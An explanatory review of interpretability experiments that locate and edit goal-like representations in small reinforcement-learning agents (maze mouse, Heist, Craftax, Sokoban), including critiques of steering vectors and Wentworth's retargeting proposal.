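Retargeting the mouse gets harder as the target gets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. In the comments on the forum post, a member of the team guessed that it would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left of a large maze and 14% for the bottom right. The unedited mouse is also less likely to go for real cheese that is far from the corner. When the team swapped in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

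These failures count against the description "reach the cheese", which predicts that the mouse will go wherever the channels place the cheese. They fit the conditional description from the regression, which predicts that the mouse will often ignore cheese in the bottom right, whether the cheese is real or written into the activations. A fair score for an edit should therefore compare its effect with how the unedited mouse responds to real cheese in the same place. Part of the pattern may arise because the unedited mouse is less likely to reach squares far from its usual route even without cheese, so an edit has more to overcome there. The team tried to allow for this by dividing the probability of reaching a square after an edit by the probability before it. With an edit to seven of the channels, this ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even where the mouse still rarely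 went.

### Two vectors that each work in one direction

The team also edited the whole layer at once with steering vectors. To make a cheese vector, they ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse on its starting square, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of a run.

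On the starting square, the subtraction must give the same activations as a maze without cheese, because the vector is the difference between the two. On other squares, the activations depend on where the mouse is, so the subtraction wasn't guaranteed to work, but it did. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the drop wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

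The team first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it had almost no effect. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain this, since the mouse misses the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square.

Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the image. Adding it would then only signal cheese where the network has already detected it. If so, a cheese vector should work in another maze only if the cheese is in roughly the same place. The team found that the vector transfers only when the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In seeds 0 and 12, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. In seed 7 it didn't, so Grietzer's explanation is a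 good approximation but incomplete.

Turner then looked for a second vector, one for the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when a corridor reaches closer to the corner of the image. So Turner opened such a corridor in a maze and subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the altered one. Adding this vector often drew the mouse to the top-right corner. In seed 0, the mouse went to the extreme top right instead of settling lower down. But subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner, and Turner writes that he doesn't know why.

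The two vectors seem to behave in opposite ways, but both may carry information about what is in the maze rather than how much the mouse wants something. The cheese is already visible, so subtracting its vector would remove information, while adding it would change little. An ordinary maze doesn't have the extra corridor, so adding the corridor vector would supply new information, and subtracting it would have nothing to remove. The table compares this explanation with the idea that the vectors carry the strength of a motivation. The predictions are an interpretation and don't come from the team.

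| Edit | If the vector carries the strength of a motivation | If it carries what is in the maze | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | less cheese-seeking | less cheese-seeking | less cheese-seeking |
| Add the cheese vector | more cheese-seeking | little change | little change |
| Subtract it in a maze with the cheese elsewhere | less cheese-seeking | little change | little change |
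| Add the top-right vector | more corner-seeking | more corner-seeking | more corner-seeking |
| Subtract the top-right vector | less corner-seeking | little change | little change |
| Add a small maze's top-right vector in a large maze | more corner-seeking | attraction to where the small maze's corner was | attraction to the middle, in one example |

The last row comes from one of Turner's less clear-cut results. The top-right vector often transfers between mazes, but when he took it from a very small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse navigated competently to the middle. This could be because the padding around a small maze leaves its top-right corner near the middle of the image. The vector would then mark a particular place in the image rather than the top-right corner of whatever maze the mouse is in. One example can't establish this, but repeating the transfer with small mazes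 at different positions in the image would be an easy way to check.

Mini and colleagues prefer a different reading of the top-right vector. They hypothesise that the network tracks how high a priority it gives to reaching the top-right corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. If so, it is hard to see why subtracting the vector wouldn't lower it. This may be because the next block of the network begins by replacing every negative activation with zero, so pushing an activation from zero to a negative value would have no effect along that route. However, the activations also have another route that skips this step. Subtracting the vector in a maze where the corridor really is open would help decide between the two readings. If the vector represents the corridor, the mouse should lose its extra attraction to the corner.

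When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top right. This shows that researchers can adjust two influences on the mouse separately, which would be useful for controlling it under either interpretation.

The cheese vector also worked on almost all of the other 14 networks. Before trying them, Turner had predicted with 80% confidence that it would clearly work on at least seven. The result was ambiguous for n = 2, which rarely goes for cheese. For n = 1 the method can't show an effect, because that mouse already ignores cheese.

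The vectors support different parts of the claim that the team found a goal. The cheese vector confirms that seeing the cheese at a particular place makes the mouse turn towards it, which is part of what "reach the cheese" means. But removing what the mouse sees would change its route whether a cheese goal was stored in that layer, in a later layer or nowhere in particular. The top-right vector is better evidence that something in the layer attracts the mouse to an area without cheese. It would have been stronger evidence of a corner goal if subtracting it had made the corner stop attracting the mouse.

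### A motivation, or only a belief about the cheese?

A similar objection applies to the 11 channels. In the comments on the forum post by Mini and colleagues, a reader asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. The reader thought it at least as likely that the channel encodes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the motivation.

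If this is right, setting an activation to +5.5 misleads the mouse without changing its goal. Similarly, moving the sign that points to a well would redirect a thirsty hiker, who would still want water.

Grietzer replied that several channels encode the cheese's location and seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Some evidence supports this. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels only passed a location to a single decision-making process, it would be odd for the same location to have different effects depending on the channel. Still, a network could well store one belief in several places and use the copies differently.

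Turner instead questioned the distinction. He counts changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as one way of changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation" he means the whole part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, whose position depends on where the cheese is if there is any. Any such motivation must be made of simpler operations that aren't themselves motivations, so he expects people to look at each part and ask where the motivation really is.

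The reader accepted that motivations must break down into simpler parts and that changing a belief can redirect behaviour, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If a mouse walks to wherever it thinks the cheese is, each belief leads to a predictable destination. But there may be no belief someone could insert that would reliably make an agent with complicated plans, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. That might require editing something more like the agent's values. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how motivations are built than in retargeting as a method of control.

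Turner is right that a goal doesn't have to sit in one place, and the channels are clearly part of the process that takes the mouse to the cheese. But his definition makes it much easier to claim that a goal representation has been found. By the same definition, the pixels that show the cheese are also part of the mouse's motivation, since changing them redirects the mouse in the same way. The team's results also support the reader's description of channel 55. The channel tracks the cheese even in places where the mouse tends to ignore the cheese, and the mouse tends to ignore artificial targets in such places too. This suggests that the channel encodes a location and that something later in the network determines whether the mouse goes there.

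Another reader agreed with Grietzer that subtracting the cheese vector stops the mouse from seeing the cheese, and suggested trying the subtraction in later layers. Removing the cheese from the pixels would obviously work, and subtracting a cheese vector should keep working for as long as the network is still mostly decoding the image. The layer where it stops working might be where the mouse starts planning its moves. This is easy to try, but activations in later layers may also depend more on where the mouse is. A vector recorded at the starting square might then stop working just because the mouse has moved.

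### An experiment that would separate belief from goal

The existing experiments can't settle the dispute, because this mouse has never had a reason to use the cheese's location for anything except going there. So believing the cheese is in a certain place and being attracted to that place lead to much the same moves. Telling them apart requires an agent that sometimes knows where the cheese is but has a good reason to go elsewhere.

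Suppose a new mouse trains in mazes that contain both cheese and a star. If the walls are green, only the cheese earns a reward, and if they are grey, only the star does. The testers place both objects at random, check that the trained mouse goes for the rewarded one, and look for a state that tracks the cheese in both kinds of maze. They then edit that state so that it represents the cheese as being on an empty square X.

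| Maze | If the state holds a belief about the cheese | If the state holds an attraction to a place |
|---|---|---|
| Green walls (cheese rewarded) | goes to X | goes to X |
| Grey walls (star rewarded) | goes to the star | goes to X |

Only the grey mazes distinguish the two. As a control, the testers would make the same kind of edit to a state that tracks the star. This should redirect the mouse in a grey maze, which would show that such edits can work there.

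Finding the goal itself takes another edit. The testers would look for a state that differs between green and grey mazes, and copy it from a grey maze into a green one that has each object on the same square. If the mouse then goes to the star, and the states that track the two objects haven't changed, the edit has changed which object the mouse pursues without changing where the network represents the objects as being.

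Even this result could instead mean that the edit made the mouse see grey walls. Ruling this out requires giving wall colour a second use during training. For example, each maze could have two doors, with the left one open when the walls are green and the right one open when they are grey. A mouse with a new goal and a mouse misled about the colour would both go for the star, but only the misled mouse would try the closed door.

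The experiment would show how the new mouse works, but the original mouse might work differently because it never had to choose between kinds of object. A network that learns to pursue several targets might keep a separate map for each or use one map for its current target. In the second case, no state would track the cheese in grey mazes, and the channels would hold something closer to "where to go next" than to a belief about cheese. A shared map is plausible because researchers later found channels that several targets share in a key-collecting agent.

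## A key-collecting agent redirected by adding one number to its activations

For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a student looked for the mechanism an agent uses to choose among several targets. The agent plays Heist, a maze game with a gem behind up to three locked doors. Each door opens with a key of the same colour, and the agent always has to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red.

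The student's network was smaller than the maze-solving mouse's, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15. The network trained for about 800 million steps on unlimited generated levels and mastered the game.

The student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks to find out what the agent prefers when nothing forces the order. Each arm holds one of the three keys or the gem, and the positions vary between trials. An agent that only wanted the gem could walk straight to it, but this one takes the blue key first 93% of the time. "Blue, then green, then red, then the gem" predicts that first choice much better than "get the gem as quickly as possible". As with the keys-and-chests agent, the first choice doesn't show whether the agent wants the keys or has kept a habit that the locks once made necessary.

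### Shared channels with different levels

Mini and colleagues had found eleven channels in the maze-solving network that track the cheese. If the Heist agent worked the same way, it would have separate channels for each key.

The student tested this in a T-shaped maze with a single object at the end of one arm. The agent walked to the object once, and at each step the student computed the network's activations with a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem in turn in the same place. The same channels responded to all four objects. A channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same pattern during the walk whichever object was there (the correlations averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one), but its overall level differed between objects.

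Those channels might still have mixed together separate signals for each key. To look for these signals, the student trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. As with the original channels, editing a single feature could redirect the agent to different objects, depending on the value the student gave it.

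This makes it plausible that the rest of the network uses the activation values to select which object to pursue. But the values could also just reflect which object is on the screen or how far the game has progressed, since the blue key is present only at an early stage of ordinary levels.

### One number added to a whole layer

If the level identifies the target, raising or lowering the level should change the target. The student ran the agent in the cross maze and added the same number, the offset, to every activation in one layer. The table shows some of the results. Conv1a is the first layer, conv2a an early one and conv4a a late one.

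| Layer | Offset | What the agent took first |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | none | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | best value for the gem | gem, 50% |

The agent could still navigate. At the most extreme offsets it more often collected nothing, but it usually reached one of the objects. Steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used on the mouse gave the student much less precise control over this agent.

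An edit that shifts the agent from 93% blue keys to 94% green keys counts as retargeting. It also looks like strong support for a description such as "this layer's level sets which key the agent wants".

### Why the offset doesn't name a goal

That description didn't predict the results. The student tried a range of offsets, saw what the agent did at each, and calls the method somewhat unprincipled because it is hard to know in advance which value will lead to which object. For example, nothing about the number 4.8 suggests a green key. Mini and colleagues could at least predict where the mouse would go from the location of their edit in the channel.

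The offsets don't follow a consistent scale either. In conv4a, lowering the activations sends the agent to the red key, while in conv2a, raising them does. The gem is easiest to reach from the first layer, where the network has barely processed the image, and the best rate for reaching it from conv4a is only 3%. The student suggests that an early edit may bypass the learned order.

The student offers a testable explanation, which is that adding a positive number to the layer might imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next. During an ordinary level, the average activation in many channels jumps each time the agent collects something. In one episode, the average in channel 18 of conv4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

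On this account, the agent's goal hasn't changed. It is still collecting the keys in the usual order, but it acts as if it had already taken the blue one. A tester could compare the two explanations by removing the blue key from the cross maze and adding 4.8 again. If the edit makes the green key the agent's goal, the agent should still take the green key first. If the edit moves the agent one stage ahead, it should skip the green key and take the red one.

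The later-stage explanation doesn't account for the negative offsets. Subtracting 5.8 should imitate a stage before the start of the game, and there is no such stage, yet the agent often goes for the red key. The student is unsure why and suggests a kind of wraparound. The size of the edit may matter. Adding 4.8 to channel 18's starting average gives −7.8, between the values at the start and end of that episode. Subtracting 5.8 gives −18.4, well below both.

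Even the positive offset poorly reproduces the activations of a later stage. Collecting the blue key changes the activations mainly around the place where the key was, whereas the offset changes them everywhere, including around the green and red keys, which the agent hasn't reached. The student accepts that the offset may not work through the pathway the network ordinarily uses to select a target.

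The probe results leave open what the layer represents. The student trained linear probes to read the current target and the direction of the next move from each layer. Accuracy for the target peaked at 99.3% in conv3a and fell to 76.8% in the second fully connected layer, which comes after the convolutional layers. Accuracy for the direction was highest in that fully connected layer, at 67.3%. The student concludes that the network first identifies its goal and then plans how to get there. But in ordinary play, the keys still in the maze determine the current target, so a probe could score 99.3% by reading which keys are left. To tell whether the layer represents the target or the remaining keys, a tester would need runs in which the agent pursues the green key while the blue one is still there.

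### Patches with values that ordinary play rarely produces

In a further experiment, the student placed the agent in a forked maze with each of the four objects at the end of a different arm. The student then edited one channel at a time, at a single position, trying a range of values for the activation. Particular ranges redirected the agent to particular objects, and several objects could share a channel. This seems to confirm that the activation's level identifies the object.

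However, most of the successful patches needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of activations in normal operation. If the network normally selected the green key by setting a channel to such a value, that value should appear regularly when the agent pursues the green key. The student therefore treats these patches as evidence about how the trained weights respond to unusual values rather than about how the agent normally chooses.

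### Setting part of the maze to zero

The student's best evidence comes from a different edit. Channel 18's activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that spot rose to nearly zero. If negative values mark places left to visit, setting them to zero should make the agent treat those places as finished.

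The student clamped the activations in chosen regions of the cross maze, holding them at zero throughout the run. The walls and objects didn't change, so the agent could still walk anywhere. In one example, the blue key was in one of three clamped regions, and the agent went to the remaining arm and took the green key. In the cross-maze tests, clamping redirected the agent to unclamped regions 100% of the time.

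The student then shuffled the objects between the arms and repeated the test. The agent avoided the clamped regions whichever objects they held. The student also removed channels from the edit one at a time and found 13 of the layer's 32 channels that were enough to keep the agent out every time. Leaving out a single important channel lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

The clamping experiment avoids two weaknesses of the offsets. The student had a reason to choose zero before seeing where the agent would go, and zero is a value these activations take in ordinary play.

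Shuffling the objects also helps to name what the edited state carries. The table compares two descriptions of the negative activations in a region.

| Test | "The blue key is here" | "This region is worth visiting" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the region with the blue key | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Clamp a region with another object | still takes the blue key elsewhere | avoids the clamped region | avoids the clamped region |

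The second test is weaker if the blue key is in an unclamped arm, because the agent would probably go there anyway. It becomes informative when the agent's usual preference can't explain the result, for instance when clamping different arms keeps the agent away from each object in turn. The agent avoided a clamped region regardless of what it contained, so "region worth visiting" is a better label than the name of any one key.

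The student also describes the negative values as suppressing future targets until the agent has finished with the earlier ones, a description that fits the clamping result poorly. If negative values kept the agent away from a region, setting them to zero should attract it, but the agent stays away.

"Region worth visiting" is still only part of a goal description. Several regions are worth visiting at the start of a level, and the description doesn't explain why the agent takes the blue key first 93% of the time, so something else must set the order. The state could also be a record of what is left to do, which the agent's goal then uses, much as channel 55 seems to record where the cheese is.

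Clamping might also work because setting 13 channels to zero removes whatever else they carry about that part of the maze, such as the presence of a corridor. The agent may avoid places about which the network has no information. Writing the negative pattern into an empty arm would test this. If the pattern marks a region as worth visiting, the agent should walk to the end of the arm. An agent that only avoids blanked-out regions would have no reason to go there.

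### Ordinary values in combinations that never occur

Clamping activations to a value they normally take may still put the network in a state it never produced during training. When a region's activations rise to nearly zero in normal play, the object there has gone. The clamping test sets them to zero while the key is still on the screen, and the other 19 channels may still respond to it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the states it produces on real inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are ordinary states. If a tester takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. With enough swaps,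 this happens for almost any shape the ordinary states could form. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the axes, because every combination of ordinary values is then also an ordinary state.

They then checked three common methods on real networks: adding a steering vector, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of distributed alignment search. In all three, the edited states diverged from the ordinary ones.

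Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The distance between edited and ordinary states was larger than the distance between two samples of ordinary states. This shows that the edited states shifted as a group, but not what share of individual edits left the ordinary range. Some experiments are likely to cause larger shifts than others. For example, Grant and colleagues mention work that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

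A shift doesn't always matter. If the next layer multiplies its input by weights W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

and the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received without v. The edited state h + v may be one that never occurs naturally, but v can't have caused the change in behaviour.

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim. It is true that clamping these 13 channels keeps the agent out of a region, however the clamping works. But if the clamping works only by producing a combination of activations that never otherwise occurs, then the claim that the agent ordinarily uses these channels to decide where to go is false.

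### How an edit can confirm the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an edit gives the expected answer through a pathway that real inputs never use. It receives four activations, a, b, c and d, and computes three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three, and the network answers "A" if the score is above zero. Each class has two kinds of real input. To turn B into A, the tester subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the difference (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each B state.

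| State | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B edited, first kind | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B edited, second kind | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

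A steering vector can work through a normal pathway on one input and an abnormal one on another. Here the edit works on both kinds of B. For the first kind, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero on every real input, so a tester would learn nothing about how the network ordinarily recognises A. For the second kind, the edit uses unit 1, which real A inputs also use. A tester who looked only at the answers would miss this difference and report complete success.

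This example is constructed, so it shows only that false confirmation is possible, not how common it is. The subspace illusion, in which an edit works through a direction that never varies on ordinary inputs, is a similar case.

An abnormal state can also cause errors that appear only in other situations. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and an extra number that depends on the context. The first edited B state gives the expected answer, A, when that number is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gives C, although a real input would produce C only above 1. Someone who tested only values below 0.75 would think the edit was safe.

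The offsets on the Heist agent could have a similar problem. The reported success rates come from a cross maze without locks, and adding 4.8 might have other effects in a level where the agent must open doors. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in different contexts and reporting how far the edited states diverge. They also suggest checking whether an edit activates units that are inactive on real inputs, a check that would have identified unit 3.

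### Keeping edited states closer to ordinary ones

Distributed alignment search normally optimises only for the right answers after a swap, so Grant and colleagues add a penalty, which they call the counterfactual latent loss, for ending up in an unusual state. If a swap is supposed to produce a state in which one variable has value u and another has value w, they average the network's states on real inputs with those values and penalise the edited state's distance from that average.

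In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. The team saw a large reduction in a simpler test, where a small network sorted artificial data into ten classes. In that test, they compared a search trained only on answers with one trained only on a modified form of the penalty.

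| What the search was trained on | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after swaps | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Closeness to ordinary states | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by almost 80%, and the IIA was slightly higher. The original search already had a nearly perfect IIA, so no one could have told from that score that its edited states were further from the ordinary ones.

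The search trained on closeness also predicted better when the team found the coordinates on one cluster of classes and tested them on another. Across the runs, a larger distance in training went with lower accuracy on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. These were small synthetic tasks, but the result gives testers a practical reason to measure divergence even if they only want to know whether an edit will keep working.

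Grant and colleagues point out that the correction reduces harmless divergence along with the harmful kind, and that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Pulling an edited state towards an average could also make a successful edit fail. In their four-activation example, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a score of zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

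Instead of searching for an offset, a tester could copy states from the Heist agent's real runs. Many of the ordinary states in which the agent heads for the green key come from levels where it has already taken the blue one. Copying such a state into the cross maze would probably redirect the agent by making the blue key seem to be gone, which changes the agent's information about the maze but not necessarily its goal. A better source would be the rare cross-maze runs in which the unedited agent goes for the green key while the blue key is still there. If copying part of its state from those runs into matching mazes made it choose green, that would be evidence that the copied part selects the target. If it didn't, those rare choices might have come from randomness in how the agent picks its moves.

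## When readable goals steer an agent and when they do not: Craftax and Sokoban

The edits to the Heist agent could send it to any of four objects, all of which it had learned to collect in training. A stricter test would be whether a tester can write any target into a single place in an agent's network. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed controlling AI systems through such a place, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search".

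### One slot for any target

The proposal assumes that a trained system has an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the system plans with a general-purpose search, a process that accepts almost any goal and works out how to reach it. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's target. It wouldn't matter which proxy goal the system had learned, because the edit would overwrite it. The researchers would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

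In its most demanding form, the intervention criterion counts "the agent's goal is X" as correct only if the agent's goal slot contains X and writing Y into it makes the agent pursue Y just as competently. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) divides the work into two steps, either of which can fail: finding the parts of the network that direct the search, and changing their content.

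Wentworth expects such a slot because hard problems break down into smaller ones. A system that can call the same search on each subproblem needs some way of telling it what to look for. In the comments on his post, one reader doubted that this would make the search easy to retarget, and used the route-finding algorithm A* as an example. A* gives each square it could examine next a score,

f(square) = g(square) + h(square),

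and examines the square with the lowest score. Here g is the number of steps from the start to that square, and h is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the steps still to go. Someone who changes the target but not the heuristic leaves the search looking in the wrong direction.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of an 11-square corridor, with its old target at the right end and its new one at the left end. With a heuristic that measures the distance to the new target, A* examines six squares to reach it. With the old heuristic, it examines the whole right side first and needs all 11. If the agent uses the old heuristic and only has time to examine eight squares, it will fail to find the new target, even though the tester edited the correct slot.

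Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for new goals. For example, it can estimate the distance between any two points in a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. Another reader objected that the best heuristics are often specific to one goal. The chess program Stockfish searches quickly because it has heuristics for winning, and most of them would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. How much a network's heuristics depend on its goal is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with how narrow its training was.

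### Probes that do no better than the raw observation

Thomas Bush (2025), in *Searching for Goals*, looked for a goal slot in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns reward for completing increasingly difficult achievements, which require it to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent needs wood to make a crafting table, and the table to make a pickaxe. If having subproblems encourages a network to develop a retargetable search, Craftax is a reasonable place to look for one.

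The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. Bush trained linear probes to predict four things from its activations: the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes trained on the raw observation, the description of the game that the agent receives as input.

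This baseline matters because an accurate probe may only be reading the agent's surroundings. If the agent has the materials for a pickaxe and is beside a crafting table, an observer can guess what it will make next. The probe on the Heist agent had the same weakness. When a probe on activations clearly beats one on the observation, the network has made some information easier to extract than it was in the input.

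A tie is harder to interpret. It shows only that linear probes found no extra information about the agent's goals in its internal representations, though Bush takes it to mean that there is none. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. If the next item is obvious in 90 moments out of 100 and a toss-up between two items in the other ten, a perfect probe on the observation would be right about 95 times, so even a perfect record of the agent's chosen item could add only five percentage points. Testing only the ten unclear moments would widen the gap to about 50% versus 100%.

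Bush then used the probes' directions as steering vectors, but this didn't make the agent pursue other goals. That fits the idea that the probes were detecting the agent's surroundings. Adding the "next item: wood" direction to the activations might do little more than signal a nearby tree. But he doesn't say which layers he edited or how strongly, so it's hard to tell how thorough the attempt was.

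### Transplanting a new reward's weights

Bush had more success changing the agent's weights. For each of 12 different rewards, he fine-tuned the agent (continued its training) for 50 million steps, with a strong penalty for changing the weights. The agent might earn reward only for killing one type of creature, making torches or arrows, mining one type of material, or placing stone on water or lava. He then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent.

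Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fine-tuned agent. Bush compared the agents by their average return over 1,000 episodes.

He also compared which weights had changed. When he repeated the fine-tuning with the same reward and five different random seeds, the sets of most-changed weights overlapped significantly, and by more than chance can explain. Two random sets of 25,000 weights from a network of 5 million would share about 125, and five random sets would almost certainly have none in common. The sets for different rewards also overlapped, in patterns that make some sense. For example, the sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which require similar skills, overlapped heavily.

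Finally, Bush transplanted the weights for two rewards at once, averaging any weights that appeared in both sets. The agent mostly pursued both goals. Each set therefore seems to act fairly independently, which would make the method useful for adjusting this agent's behaviour.

### Did the transplants reveal a goal or install one?

The small number of weights might suggest that the agent already had these goals and that fine-tuning only strengthened one of them. All 12 rewards were for things that are useful in the ordinary game, and the original agent had been rewarded for ten of them the first time it did each one in an episode. It already knew how to mine coal, for example, so it may have needed only a small change to mine it all the time.

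But the transplanted weights come from training on the new reward, so they can't show by themselves what the agent pursued before. It also isn't surprising that so few were enough, because the penalty discouraged fine-tuning from changing more. The overlap between seeds shows that training tends to change the same weights when it has to produce the same behaviour. Those weights could be where the original agent stores an inclination to mine coal, or just where training can easily add one.

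As a further test, Bush could fine-tune the agent to do something it had no reason to do in the ordinary game, such as walking in circles. If that also required changing only 500 to 50,000 weights, the small number wouldn't be evidence of an existing goal. He could also reverse a transplant by changing the same weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the cow-hunting weights set how strongly the original agent is already inclined to hunt cows, the agent should then hunt fewer cows than usual and otherwise play normally.

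Bush considers the results inconclusive. The weights might score how attractive each action is for a particular goal, but he thinks they probably strengthen reflexes instead, which are immediate responses to certain conditions. For example, the coal weights might make the agent more likely to mine any coal it sees. He describes the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes, but not a retargetable capacity for long-term reasoning.

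Good performance on a task with several stages doesn't refute this. To mine iron, the agent needs a stone pickaxe and has to make other tools first, but it had already learned to do this in the ordinary game. A series of reflexes, each triggered by the contents of the inventory, could take it through the same stages.

Under either interpretation, the agent doesn't meet Wentworth's standard. Each transplant requires fine-tuning on a particular reward and produces weights for that reward. Bush found no common slot into which he could write an arbitrary target.

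### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Bush could not steer the Craftax agent with its probes, but similar probes worked well on an agent that plays Sokoban, which Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so it helps to plan ahead.

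The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and it runs all three three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the grid. The network has no built-in simulator of the game or planning algorithm.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two concepts for each square:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.
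- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value for each square depends on what the agent does later, so the team could label the squares only after the episode had ended. The simplest probes used the 32 activations for one square and had 160 parameters, which left little room for memorising answers. The team scored the probes with macro F1, which gives all five values equal weight, because most squares have the value "never" and a probe that always predicted it would have had high accuracy.

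The probes on activations did far better than probes on the observation. But this baseline is easier to beat than the one in Craftax, because the simplest Sokoban baseline also saw only one square, which isn't enough to predict the agent's route. The result shows that the network brings information from elsewhere on the board to each square, but it doesn't show by itself that this information is a plan.

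The pattern of arrows across the whole board is better evidence. The arrows that the probes read tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets, and they change as the network computes. Paths often grow forward from a box and backward from a target until they meet. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows became better predictors of its later actions.

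Other work supports this account. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that a similar network's plan affects its behaviour and improves with more computation. The agent learned to pace around to give itself time to improve the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues partly worked out the network's planning algorithm and also found that it searches from both ends.

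### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The unedited agent takes the short route. In 200 levels the agent chooses where to walk, and in another 200 it chooses where to push a box. Each set consists of rotations and reflections of 25 original levels.

A probe's direction for a value, such as "never" or "left", is a list of 32 numbers. The team added it to the activations for a square:

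edited activations = activations + α × direction

The strength α was 1 in the main experiment. The researchers added "never" to the squares on the short route and an arrow to the square where the long route begins. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an agent that just became confused counted as a failure. As a control, they repeated the edits with directions from untrained random probes, scaled to a similar size.

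| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the agent's route worked almost every time, and the edits to the box's route worked more often than not. Random directions also worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route in layer 3, five random probes succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have succeeded more than half the time. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. An edit's success rate therefore means little without a random control, and results varied too much between probes for one random direction to be enough.

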